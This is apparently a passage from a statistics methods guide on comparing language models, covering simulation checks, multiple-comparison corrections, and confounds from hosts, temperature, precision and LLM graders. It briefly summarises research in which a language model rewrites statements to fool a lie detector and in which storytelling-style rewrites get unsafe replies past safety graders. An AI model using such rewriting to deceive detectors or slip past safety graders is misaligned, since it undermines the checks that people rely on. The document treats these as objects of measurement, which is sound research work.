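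Measures of the same data usually overlap, which makes the actual false-positive rate hard to guess. In *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements*, von der Malsburg and Angele (2016) simulated reading experiments in which researchers analyse four related measures of how long a reader looks at a word. The simulations showed that a correction was needed, although many researchers in the field had assumed that the overlap made it unnecessary. A stricter threshold kept false positives under control with only a moderate loss of power. An informal rule requiring two significant measures worked poorly, particularly when the real effect appeared in only one. A researcher who calculates excess bits, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a summed chi-square and a kernel distance on the same answers faces a similar problem.

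The estimated rates have an error of their own because the number of simulated datasets is finite. For a rate r from R datasets, this *Monte Carlo standard error* is

√[r(1 − r)/R]

With 1,000 datasets, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for a false-positive rate of 5% and 1.3 points for a power of 80%, so an observed false-positive rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate of 5%. With only 100 datasets, the standard errors rise to 2.2 and 4 points. That may be acceptable for a rough comparison of designs, but not for checking a false-positive rate. If none of R datasets gives a false positive, the standard-error formula returns zero, which is misleading. An exact 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/R), or 0.3% for 1,000 datasets.

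### Simulations that changed what a study could claim

In Ali's *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), a simulation weakened a positive result. Ali asked whether certain questions tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together across models, as one might expect if the models lacked the same piece of knowledge. 24 models answered 500 multiple-choice questions, with the options in four different positions. Most of the pattern came from the models preferring particular answer letters. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model was right in all four positions, a smaller pattern remained, with a p-value of 0.026 or 0.041 depending on which of two standard models of ability was the null hypothesis.

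Ali then simulated 300 datasets from each of these ability models, so that only overall ability linked the questions. The test based on the more flexible ability model should have rejected the null hypothesis in 5% of datasets. It rejected it in 6.7% of datasets from the flexible model and 8.7% of those from the simpler one, and the second rate exceeded the 7.5% limit that Ali had set in advance. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 5.7% to 12.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain why it was above 5%.

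To correct this, Ali recalibrated the test by replacing each p-value with the share of simulated null datasets that had a p-value at least as small. For example, if 8.7% of null datasets give p ≤ 0.05, an observed 0.05 becomes 0.087. The recalibrated values ranged from 0.017 to 0.057, depending on the null and the simulated data, and Ali describes the remaining pattern as marginal. Recalibration corrects the false-positive rate only if the simulated null resembles the real one, and here the result depended on which ability model generated the data.

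In the same paper, Ali also used simulation to check how much a negative result could rule out. When a single model answered the questions repeatedly with independent random draws, Ali found no sign that the answers to particular questions were right or wrong together. Ali then added a common influence of known strength to simulated data. For one model, the test detected a weak influence in every simulation when it affected all 173 questions whose answers varied. For another model, which had only 43 such questions, the test detected it 47% of the time. The test missed an influence on just nine questions in at least three quarters of simulations, even when the influence was four times as strong. The negative result is therefore evidence against a widespread influence for the model with 173 questions, but the test could easily have missed a small group of linked questions.

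Simulation can also show that a test is unsuitable for language models. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) examines a test, developed for brain recordings, of whether responses to a faint stimulus vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states. Van Rooyen simulated data like those from a language model, with 1,000 datasets at each of twelve settings in which responses varied smoothly. The unmodified test wrongly found two states in 989 of the 12,000 datasets.

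That is an average of 8%, but 651 of the errors came from a single setting, where the false-positive rate was 65%. The other eleven settings averaged about 3%. In the worst setting, the stimulus strength needed to produce a response varied widely between items. The original test assumes one threshold for all items, so when a stimulus was strong enough for some items but not others, the test wrongly indicated two states. Simulating only one setting could have missed this problem. An average also depends on which settings the researcher includes, so it is better to report the rate for each.

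An adapted version of the test made no false detections in the same 12,000 datasets and found two states in 599 of the 600 datasets that had them, although van Rooyen notes that these were all easy cases. But the test's 95% confidence interval contained the average estimate in fewer than 90% of datasets at six of the twelve smooth settings. A simulation that counted only correct and incorrect decisions would not have revealed this defect. Van Rooyen concludes that the procedure can't yet support a confirmatory result.

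Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, used simulation to choose a sample size. They compared how well people and a language model could fool an automatic lie detector by rewriting true statements to look false and false ones to look true. The main question was whether the gap between people and the model depended on the direction of the rewriting. They fitted a statistical model to 386 pilot attempts and simulated 1,000 datasets for each sample size. With the pilot's topics and statements held fixed, 304 attempts gave 76% power and 456 gave 93%. When they set the effect to zero, the false-positive rate was close to 5%.

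Pilot studies often overestimate effects, so the researchers repeated the simulation with 75%, 50% and 25% of the observed effect. At half the effect, the version with fixed topics and statements needed 1,216 attempts to reach acceptable power. At a quarter, no sample size they tried was enough. They chose a target of 650, which would give the study enough power if the pilot had overestimated the effect moderately, but not if it had done so severely.

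Two later changes gave the study less power than planned. Exclusions left 501 of the 660 attempts, and the researchers reported results at a threshold of p < 0.01, although they had simulated power at 0.05. Under a normal approximation, 93% power at 0.05 falls to about 81% at 0.01. The effect was large enough that neither change mattered, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

### Unreliable pilots and exaggerated results

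A simulation is only as accurate as the profiles it starts from, and small pilots estimate those profiles poorly. Suppose two identical models both say yes half the time on forty items, and a pilot collects eight answers per item from each. By chance alone, the observed rates on an item will typically differ by 25 points. If researchers use these rates as the models' true profiles, the simulation will include the chance gaps as real differences. For a study with ten samples per item, it will predict that the summed chi-square has about 99% power, even though the models are identical.

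Smoothing can cause the opposite problem. If one model always answers *oak* and another always answers *maple*, four pilot samples from each and a list of twenty possible trees give each model's answer a smoothed probability of only 5/24. The two simulated models then share five sixths of their probability, so the predicted power is far too low. Smoothing can also create differences. If there are only two possible answers, a model that always answers *oak* gets a smoothed probability of 0.83 for *oak* from four samples and 0.99 from a hundred. The two pilots would differ by 16 percentage points even though they sampled the same model.

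Unsmoothed profiles can also mislead, because a pilot with few samples misses rare answers, so the simulated models vary less than the real ones. That can make a noise floor calculated from the simulation too low. Researchers can reduce these problems by building both profiles from one pilot, with a chosen difference between them, and by repeating the simulation with several plausible profiles. Von der Malsburg and Angele similarly drew the settings for each simulated experiment from a range between those of two very different published studies.

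Noise in a pilot also affects plans to give more samples to items whose answers vary more. If a model answers yes to an item 80% of the time, four pilot answers will all be the same in 41% of pilots, and in those pilots the item will appear to need no more samples. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi (2024) showing that, with a small pilot, this kind of allocation can be less efficient than dividing the samples equally.

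The effect found in a small study is an especially poor guide to the sample size needed next if the researchers chose it because it was significant. Suppose again that one model says yes to an item 70% of the time and the other 50%, but with only ten samples from each. A permutation test can't reach p < 0.05 unless the observed gap is at least 50 points. It detects the difference in about 5% of studies, and in those studies the average observed gap is 62 points, about three times the true gap of 20. The average observed rates in those studies are about 90% and 28%. If researchers put those rates into the sample-size formula, it gives about six samples per model for the next study, instead of 90.

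This is a *Type M* error, an error of magnitude. A *Type S* error is a significant result with the wrong sign. Both become more common as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an example from Gelman and Carlin (2014) in which a study has 6% power. Its significant results exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them have the wrong sign. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates a median power of 13% in a collection of medical trials. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9, compared with about 1.12 at 80% power.

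The same thing happens within a study when researchers pick out its most striking items. The forty-item design above has good power for all the items together, if they all differ, but very little for any single item. To describe the difference on an item that stands out, researchers should collect new samples for it, or at least shrink the estimate with a hierarchical model.

*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) recommends calculating power and both kinds of error from a theoretically plausible effect size rather than from the study's own estimate. The calculation helps researchers choose a sample size before a study and judge afterwards how far a significant result may be exaggerated. There may be no theory for how large a change is plausible between two releases of a language model, but a developer can usually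 decide how large a change would matter. If a 10-point rise in compliance on a particular request would stop a release, the developer should plan to detect a 10-point rise, even if the pilot showed 30.

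## Comparing many pairs of models

Picking out the most striking result is also a problem when researchers compare many models. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 models form 6 pairs and the 105 models in the One-Word Census form 5,460. If all 105 had the same profile and researchers tested every pair at the 5% threshold, they would report about 273 false differences on average.

Even with only six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. In a simulation of four models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found a chance of about 19% across the six pairwise tests, which weren't independent because each model appears in three pairs.

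### Limiting false discoveries

One remedy is to limit the *familywise error rate*, the probability of reporting even one false difference. The *Bonferroni correction* does this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, m. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

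Researchers also have to decide which tests to count in the correction. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for comparing models, ranks nine models on a general-knowledge test and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking. It corrects for all 36 pairs, because the ranking depends on all of them. After correction, the p-value for the 1.3-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B is 0.065, so the gap isn't significant even with 14,042 questions. *CADEngBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, compares eight models and applies Holm's method separately to the 28 pairs on each metric. On three metrics, between 16 and 18 pairs differ significantly, and on a fourth none do. Because this allows a 5% chance of a false positive on each metric, the chance of at least one across these four can be as high as 20%.

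With thousands of pairs, avoiding even one false positive requires a very strict threshold. Researchers therefore often limit the *false discovery rate* instead. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) defines it as the expected value of V/max(R, 1), where R is the number of reported differences and V is the number of those that are false. The usual method is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*:

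1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and report that difference and all those with smaller p-values.

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives an exercise with five p-values, which the table shows in order.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
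| 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The first three differences are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. The first two p-values are above their own thresholds, but the third meets its threshold, and the method then includes every difference with a smaller p-value. If there were no real differences, we would expect 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 p-values at or below 0.03. There are three, so the estimated share of false discoveries among them is 0.15/3, or 5%. No difference is significant under Holm's method, because the smallest p-value is above its threshold.

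The 5% limit applies to an average over many studies, not to the probability that a particular reported difference is false. If no models differ, the procedure reports differences in at most 5% of studies, but all of those differences are false. If some models do differ, at least half of the reported differences could still be false in up to 10% of studies.

### A lone difference among 5,460 pairs

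If only one pair in the census differs, its p-value has to be at or below 0.05/5,460, or about 0.000009, for Benjamini–Hochberg to report it. Since B relabellings can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), a permutation test needs at least 109,199 of them, and with that many, none may give a statistic as large as the real one. With 10,000 relabellings, Benjamini–Hochberg can't report any pair unless at least 11 pairs have p-values near the minimum of 0.0001.

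The results in *evalci* appear to show this limit. Several adjusted p-values are 0.0036, which is 36 × 0.0001, so the unadjusted values were probably the smallest the resampling could produce. With 5,460 pairs, the same minimum would give an adjusted value of 0.55 under Holm's method.

More relabellings help only if there is enough data. With eight answers from each model, the smallest possible p-value on one item is 2/12,870, or 0.00016, even if the two models have no answer in common. The stricter threshold also lowers power. To detect a difference between 70% and 50% on a single yes/no item with 80% power, a study needs about 320 samples from each model at this threshold, compared with 90 at the usual one.

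The threshold is less strict when many pairs differ. If half of the 5,460 pairs are significant, the largest p-value among them can be as high as 0.025. Whether a study reports a difference between two models can therefore depend on which other models are in the panel.

### The census's affinity test

Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs for *affinity* (whether two models share more rare answers than expected) rather than difference. A discovery is therefore an unexpected similarity, and finding none doesn't mean that the models behave differently.

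He ran three tests, each with a different null assumption about how often two models would match without any special connection. He applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each at a 5% false discovery rate and used simulated null distributions where the counts were too small for a normal approximation.

| Test | What the null model accounts for | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance matches with a random partner | 259 |
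| 2 | How often each model avoids the most common answer | 515 |
| 3 | That habit, and how far down the list each model then goes | 0 |

The first test counts shared answers, giving more weight to rarer ones, and compares the result with that expected from a random partner. This accounts for chance matches between typical models, but some models avoid the panel's most common answer far more often than others. For example, 91% of condiment answers other than *ketchup* are *mustard*. Two models that each avoid *ketchup* half the time will both answer *mustard* in about 21% of paired runs, even if they choose independently. Pairing one of them with a model that avoids *ketchup* 10% of the time lowers this to about 4%. The first pair would therefore appear to have an affinity, even though the two models share only a tendency to avoid the most common answer.

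The second test accounts for that habit. It flagged more pairs than the first, which is possible because it has its own null rather than adding a condition to the first test. The top pairs were models from the same family, such as Hermes 3 405B with Hermes 4 405B, and Llama 3.3 with Llama 4. But models also differ in how common their alternatives are when they avoid the most common answer. The panel's second or third choice made up 82% of Claude Opus 4.5's distinct alternative answers, compared with 18% of Phi-4's. Two models that usually give the second or third choice will often match, while two that usually give rarer answers will match less often, but each match will count for more.

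The third test accounted for both habits and flagged no pairs. The earlier discoveries therefore don't establish any special connection, even though Benjamini–Hochberg should have kept the share of them due to chance near 5%. The correction limits how often researchers wrongly reject the null model they chose, but it can't make up for an ordinary explanation that the null model leaves out.

Finding no discoveries is weak evidence against affinity because, according to Parikh, a single pair shares too few rare answers across 96 categories for the test to have much power. Suppose two models would be expected to share two rare answers by chance, and the count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. To be the only discovery among 5,460 pairs, a pair would then need at least 11 shared rare answers. Even if a real affinity tripled the expected number to six, the test would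 detect it only about 4% of the time.

The third test may have missed one very strong affinity. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 165 models on 40 prompts that ask for one-word answers, with 30 samples of each prompt for most models. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, was 0.141 bits from an open Qwen3 235B model. The typical distance was 0.140 bits between two halves of one model's samples and 0.463 bits between different models. Bruckner presents this as a statistical result, not a claim about the vendor's intentions. The census panel includes Palmyra X5 and a version of Qwen3 235B, but the third test did not flag them. If they are nearly the same model, the test missed a pair that should have been the easiest to detect.

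### Pooling pairs by family

An effect too small to detect in one pair of models may be clear when researchers pool many pairs. If pairs share three rare answers on average when chance alone would produce two, a single pair provides almost no evidence of the excess. A hundred independent pairs would share about 300 rare answers in total, compared with about 200 by chance alone, and the chance total would typically vary by only about 14.

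Parikh pooled pairs of models by family, a group of related models such as GPT or Llama. For each prompt, he calculated the share of run pairs in which models A and B give the same answer, ignoring the panel's most common answer. He weighted each match by −log₂ of that answer's share of the panel's answers, then added the results over all the prompts to get a score s(A, B). Suppose a prompt asks for a cheese, A names gouda in all eight runs, B names it in four of eight, and gouda makes up 5% of the panel's answers. Half of the 64 run pairs match and the weight is 4.32 bits, so the prompt adds 0.5 × 4.32 = 2.16 bits to s(A, B).

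The family statistic, D, is the average score of pairs from the same family minus the average score of pairs from different families. To estimate the D that habits alone would produce, Parikh sorted the answers to each prompt into three bands (the most common answer, the second and third most common, and the rest) and replaced each answer with a random one from the same band. This preserves how often a model avoids the most common answer and roughly how uncommon its other answers are, but removes its preference for particular words.

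The observed D was 6.01 bits. In 1,000 datasets simulated under the null, D averaged 2.66 bits with a standard deviation of 0.04, giving a p-value below 0.001. The null average is well above zero because relatives have similar habits. The remaining 3.35 bits suggest that relatives also share particular rare answers. This excess is small for any one pair, about what two models would gain by always giving the same alternative answer to one more of the 96 prompts, if that answer made up 10% of the panel's answers.

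Parikh also identified each model's nearest neighbour, the model it most resembled. Of the 93 models with at least one relative on the panel, 56 (60%) had a relative as their nearest neighbour. The same null, which reflects habits alone, gave 43.0 (46%), with a standard deviation of 2.2.

Bruckner found almost the same success rate, with a model's nearest neighbour belonging to the same family 59.5% of the time. But he compared this with a chance rate of 18.4%, based on the sizes of the families, so his result is 3.2 times its baseline, while Parikh's is only 1.3 times. Similar habits are a legitimate clue to a model's family, which is what Bruckner wanted to identify. Parikh had to account for those habits first because he wanted to know whether relatives share particular answers.

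The family results are strong evidence that models in the same family share rare answers on average, but not that every family does. The average is taken over pairs, so a family of 16 models, such as GPT, contributes 120 pairs, while a family of two contributes one. The lowest band also groups the fourth most common answer with the rarest, so part of the excess could still come from differences in how far down the list of answers models go. The results don't show why models in the same family match. They may have inherited answers from the same base model or learned them from similar training data.

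The pooled result is even less informative about any one pair, because a positive average could come from a small affinity in most related pairs or a strong one in a few. A model's nearest neighbour is also unreliable evidence of a relationship, since 37 of the 93 models most resembled a model from another family.

### Pairs that share a model

Each census model appears in 104 pairs, so one unusual batch of answers affects 104 comparisons. If all the models are identical, the average number of false positives at the 5% threshold is still 273, but the number varies much more between studies than it would if the 5,460 tests were independent. If researchers compare the models' average scores, and these are normally distributed with equal noise, the standard deviation is about 89, compared with 16 for independent tests.

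The dependence also complicates the guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or have *positive regression dependence*. This roughly means that a low p-value in one test never makes low p-values in the others less likely. Pairwise comparisons don't generally meet this condition. If model B scores too high by chance, the difference A − B is too low and B − C is too high.

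In *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, Liu, Leung and Shao (2017) proved that the procedure still works for comparisons of averages, as earlier simulations had suggested. The result holds in the limit as the numbers of groups and samples grow, and requires at least one clear difference among the groups. This is reassuring for comparing average scores across a large panel, but it doesn't cover Parikh's counts of shared rare answers or guarantee the error rate with eight samples per prompt.

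A more conservative version of Benjamini–Hochberg works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.2 for 5,460 tests. A lone discovery would then need a p-value of about 0.000001, which requires about a million relabellings. *Dependence correction of multiple tests with applications to sparsity* (2019) notes that this correction substantially reduces power when there are many tests. Researchers can instead check the ordinary procedure by simulating the whole panel from one profile. They need to generate each model's answers once and reuse them in all its pairs, because simulating each pair separately would remove the dependence.

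### Designs that need fewer tests

The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to name a few pairs in advance. A developer might name each new release and its predecessor. With ten pairs, a lone discovery needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, which is possible with 199 relabellings. Researchers who don't know which pairs will be interesting can explore one batch of answers, choose a few pairs, and test those on new samples. If they test the chosen pairs on the same answers, they still have to correct for every pair they looked at.

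Parikh's result for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, based on 10,000 shuffles, would be strong evidence of a difference for a pair named in advance, but it could not qualify as the only discovery among all 5,460 pairs.

Researchers who only need to know whether models differ from one particular model can compare each of them with that reference. For 105 models, this takes 104 tests instead of 5,460, and a lone discovery needs a p-value of about 0.0005. Every test depends on the reference model's samples, so an unusual batch from it could distort all the results. The reference should therefore have more samples than the others. If all samples cost the same and vary equally, it is best to draw about ten times (√104) as many from the reference as from each other model.

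Bruckner proposes a design of this kind for checking commercial endpoints, in which each endpoint is compared with a trusted copy of its advertised model. At the threshold where false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common, the error rate is 7.3%. An auditor who checked 165 honest endpoints at that threshold would flag about 12 of them, so this design also needs a correction or a second round of tests.

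A single hierarchical model can replace the separate tests. For the affinity scores, it could estimate an overall level, each AI model's tendency to match others, an effect for each family, and a remainder for each pair. Shrinking the remainders toward zero would keep a pair with a few chance matches from standing out. The estimated spread of the remainders would show how much pairs really vary, which the family average can't show. But shrinkage could also reduce a real affinity, particularly if almost no other pairs have one and the analysis assumes normally distributed remainders.

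## Differences caused by settings and by the spread of answers

A difference that survives correction for multiple comparisons may still have little to do with the models, because the tests don't identify its cause. For example, a test can correctly find a difference between two copies of the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training) if one host runs the model with reasoning on and another runs it with reasoning off. Before researchers claim that one model is more conventional or more compliant than another, they need to check whether temperature, reasoning mode, the host, numerical precision, the system prompt, answer length or the grader could explain the result.

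### Different preferred answers or a wider spread

Two models can prefer different answers, or they can prefer the same answer and vary around it by different amounts. Suppose a model names cheddar 60% of the time, gouda 30% and brie 10%. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. The order of preference stays the same, but using the new distribution to predict answers from the old one takes an average of 0.18 extra bits per answer. A researcher who didn't know about the temperature change could mistake this for a change in the model's preferences.

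Parikh repeated all the One-Word Census prompts at a requested temperature of 0 and scored the new answers against the original pool, to separate preference from spread. This also showed which routes (the paths from OpenRouter to a hosted model) applied the setting. He counted a route as applying it if the number of different answers per run, measured over four runs, fell by at least 0.05. Of the 105 routes, 58 met this threshold, and the other 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

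This criterion is less reliable for models that hardly vary. Claude Opus 4.5 averages about 1.2 different answers in eight runs, so its ratio over four runs can't be much above 0.30, and the lowest possible ratio is 0.25. Its route could barely have met the criterion even if it had applied the setting. Some of the 47 routes may therefore apply temperature 0 after all.

Where the greedy setting worked, the re-run separated models that had looked similar. WizardLM-2 had the fifth-highest surprisal in the census, at 3.04 bits, but fell to 0.94 bits, the lowest of all. Its preferred answers are conventional, and its high score came from how widely its answers varied. Phi-4 fell from 5.30 to 3.32 bits but still had the highest score, so even its preferred answers are unusual.

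The two DeepSeek versions differ in both ways. At temperature 1, v3.2 scored 3.23 bits and v3-0324 scored 1.61, a gap of 1.62 bits. In the greedy re-run, they scored 2.03 and 1.48, a gap of 0.55. Because about two thirds of the gap disappeared, Parikh concludes that v3.2's training mostly widened the spread of its answers. The remaining gap suggests that its preferred answers also moved away from the panel's.

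The most common answers of the two versions differ on 40 of the 96 prompts, but this overstates how often their most probable answers differ. A model that names cheddar 60% of the time and gouda 40% would name gouda more often in 17% of sets of eight runs, and both equally often in another 23%. The answers from v3.2 vary a lot, so its most common answer in eight runs will often not be its most probable one.

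For routes that ignore temperature 0, Parikh's score on each model's most common answers is more useful. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 is 0.73 bits on that score and 0.57 bits on the ordinary one, so a wider spread of answers doesn't explain it. Fable 5's most common answers are less common on the panel than Sonnet 5's.

This modal-answer score removes only part of the effect of spread. Its correlation with the number of different answers a model gives is 0.66, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary score. WizardLM-2 still scores 1.95 bits on it, about twice its greedy score, because eight runs are often too few to identify its most likely answer. The problem is much smaller for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, which average about 1.6 and 1.4 different answers in eight runs.

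The Claude routes ignored temperature 0, so neither the re-run nor the modal-answer score can show whether those preferences come from the weights or from how Anthropic serves the models.

### Reasoning, hosts and precision

Reasoning mode can change answers as much as switching to another model. The census used each route's default reasoning setting. When Parikh turned reasoning off in the 25 models that allow it, their mean surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, and 22 of the 25 became less conventional. The average change of 0.56 bits is almost exactly the gap between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. Reasoning can also affect which answers are missing, because some models used up their token limit before they answered.

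The host is harder to control. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, points out that OpenRouter spreads requests across several providers by default. Some of those providers limited replies to fewer tokens than the exam allowed, so the study excluded them wherever a provider with a higher limit was available. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may also serve 8-bit or smaller versions of a model without disclosing it.

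*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for one open model, gpt-oss-120B. Their overall quality scores differed by up to 4.8 points, and their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, differed by up to 9.5 points, or about three of its 30 problems. The best and worst of 19 identical endpoints would also differ somewhat by chance.

Large differences between models usually remain when the serving software (the backend) changes. When Pape and colleagues ran five models on different backends, the models ranked in the same order as on the reference backend in 19 of 20 combinations of backend and benchmark. In the remaining case, one model's 2.5-point lead over another on a science test became a deficit of half a point, or one question. Close comparisons are therefore the most likely to depend on the backend.

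Changing a model's numerical precision can change its text even when repeated runs at the same precision are identical. BF16 and FP16 both store each number in 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range with fewer significant digits. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six small open models in both formats with greedy decoding. Each format gave the same text every time, but the two formats gave different texts on 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

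The effect of changing the format depends on what is measured. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the change altered whether the final answer was correct on 19% of a set of mathematics problems. On a set of programming problems, the model wrote identical text in both formats in only 26% of cases, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result in 98%.

System prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) can also differ between models. At first, the open models on the French site ran without one, while proprietary models typically come with default instructions. *compar:IA* reports that one open model, Chocolatine, needed its own system prompt to perform comparably. Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison uniform but may not show each model at its best.

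Differences in answer length can also look like differences in content. In an early trial of the census, Parikh let models answer freely and compared their replies using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Ernie 4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier in content, but when he read the replies, he found that it stood out for its verbosity and formatting. When limited to one word, it scored 1.38 bits, in the more conventional half of the panel, and every answer it gave was also given by at least one other model.

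### Graders that treat models differently

Researchers can check whether one-word answers match exactly, but a grader has to decide whether a longer reply complies, refuses or contains an error. The grader is often another language model, and its mistakes may depend on which model wrote the reply.

Suppose models A and B both comply with 20% of harmful requests. The grader misses 10% of the compliant replies from either model. It also wrongly marks 5% of A's refusals as compliant, but 15% of B's, because B describes at length what it is refusing to do. If p is the true rate, β the share of compliant replies that the grader misses and α the share of refusals that it marks as compliant, the measured rate is

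(1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

For A this gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 22%. For B it gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8, or 30%. The models comply equally often, but the grader reports a gap of 8 percentage points. With 1,000 replies from each model, the p-value would be below 0.0001. The grader would still label 90% of all the replies correctly, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. If its error rates were the same for both models, it couldn't create a gap between models that comply equally often, but it would shrink a real one.

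Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a grader that reversed a comparison in this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o handled simulated requests from retail customers, and a program checked whether the shop's database ended in the correct state. Claude succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%. But when GPT-6 Sol graded the conversations, GPT-4o came out 17.8 points ahead (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1). Three other graders got the order right but exaggerated Claude's lead.

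The cause seems to have been Claude's habit of using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy told agents not to do. Claude did this in every conversation, while GPT-4o did it much less often. Across the retail test and a similar one for an airline, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in 32% of those rejections. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's and never cited the rule. Without the rejections that cite it, the two totals would be almost equal, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. GPT-6 Sol was instructed to judge whether the agent had followed the policy, which the database check did not cover, so the rejections weren't simply mistakes, and part of the reversal came from measuring two different things.

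Li also compared three graders with software tests on code written by 35 agents. One grader, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's solutions that had failed the tests and 69% of another's. All three graders accepted failed solutions from stronger agents more often, which can exaggerate a new release's improvement over an old one. For one upgrade, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while two of the graders showed significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Software tests also make mistakes, but another model's review of a sample of the disagreements gave no sign that these mistakes explained the pattern.

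A reply's style alone can affect how it is graded. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite the same replies in different styles. A storytelling style made some safety graders more likely to accept unsafe replies, although the rewriting had almost no effect on human judgments. The grader's instructions can also affect the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the grading prompt. The range differed for other models, so rewording the prompt can also change the measured gap between two models.

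Researchers can correct a measured rate if they know the grader's error rates. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the equation above for p:

p = (measured rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

With B's own error rates, this gives the correct answer, (0.30 − 0.15)/0.75, or 20%. With A's error rates, it gives (0.30 − 0.05)/0.85, or 29%, so the false gap grows from 8 points to 9. The increase was larger in Li's coding data, where correcting each new release with the previous release's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

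It is better to check the grader on replies from both models to the same items. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) did this for different follow-up prompts rather than different models. An automatic scorer had agreed with a reference grader on 92% of a balanced sample. But on 300 matched cases, one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer and by 2.3 points according to the reference grader. The reference grader was also a language model, so this difference does not prove that the scorer was wrong. Crayton estimates that such a check needs about 292 truly negative replies from each condition to detect a 10-point difference in false-positive rates.

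### Controls that use the same model

The most direct way to test whether a setting could explain a difference is to change that setting and keep the model fixed. Parikh ran the final version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on his own machine with 8-bit weights, and it scored 3.57 bits, while the same model served through OpenRouter scored 1.90. The two setups gave the same most common answer on 58 of 96 prompts, close to the 56 for the two DeepSeek versions, which are different models. Precision, sampling defaults and other settings may all have differed, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap. It does show that a gap the size of the one between the DeepSeek versions can occur without a change of model.

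A comparison of two open models should therefore run both on the same two hosts. If A and B differ in the same way on each host, and by more than either model differs from itself between hosts, the host is an unlikely explanation. Parikh had earlier repeated some of the prompts with both DeepSeek versions on one host, and the contrast reappeared. This rules out a difference between hosts as the cause, although a single host could still use different defaults for each model. The endpoint audits described earlier test whether a host's answers match those of the published weights.

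Researchers can use the same design to test settings, by running both models with reasoning on and off, or at two temperatures, and checking whether the gap between the models remains. If the gap appears only with reasoning on, they should say so when they report it. They can't compare temperatures on a closed service that ignores the requested temperature.

Interleaving requests to the two models in random order protects the comparison against changes over time. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured the providers of several open models three times over about six weeks. The cheapest acceptable provider changed in 4 of 17 cases in one interval and 2 of 18 in the other, because of changes in quality, availability and the list of providers. Random order also helps when there are outages. In Li's coding study, one grader stopped responding after 87% of its verdicts,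 but because the requests were in random order, the missing verdicts didn't all belong to the last few agents. Random order doesn't help when particular prompts cause the failures, as seems to have happened with another grader.

Blind grading hides which model wrote each reply and presents the replies in random order. The grader can't react to a model's name, but it can still react to its style. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without names. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only 0.09 places. Longer answers also ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length. A blind grader should therefore come from a different family than the models being compared, and researchers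 still need to check its errors on each model's replies.

| Control | Explanation it addresses | Claim it supports if the difference remains |
|---|---|---|
| Both models on the same two hosts | One host's precision, software or defaults | The difference doesn't depend on which of the two hosts runs the models |
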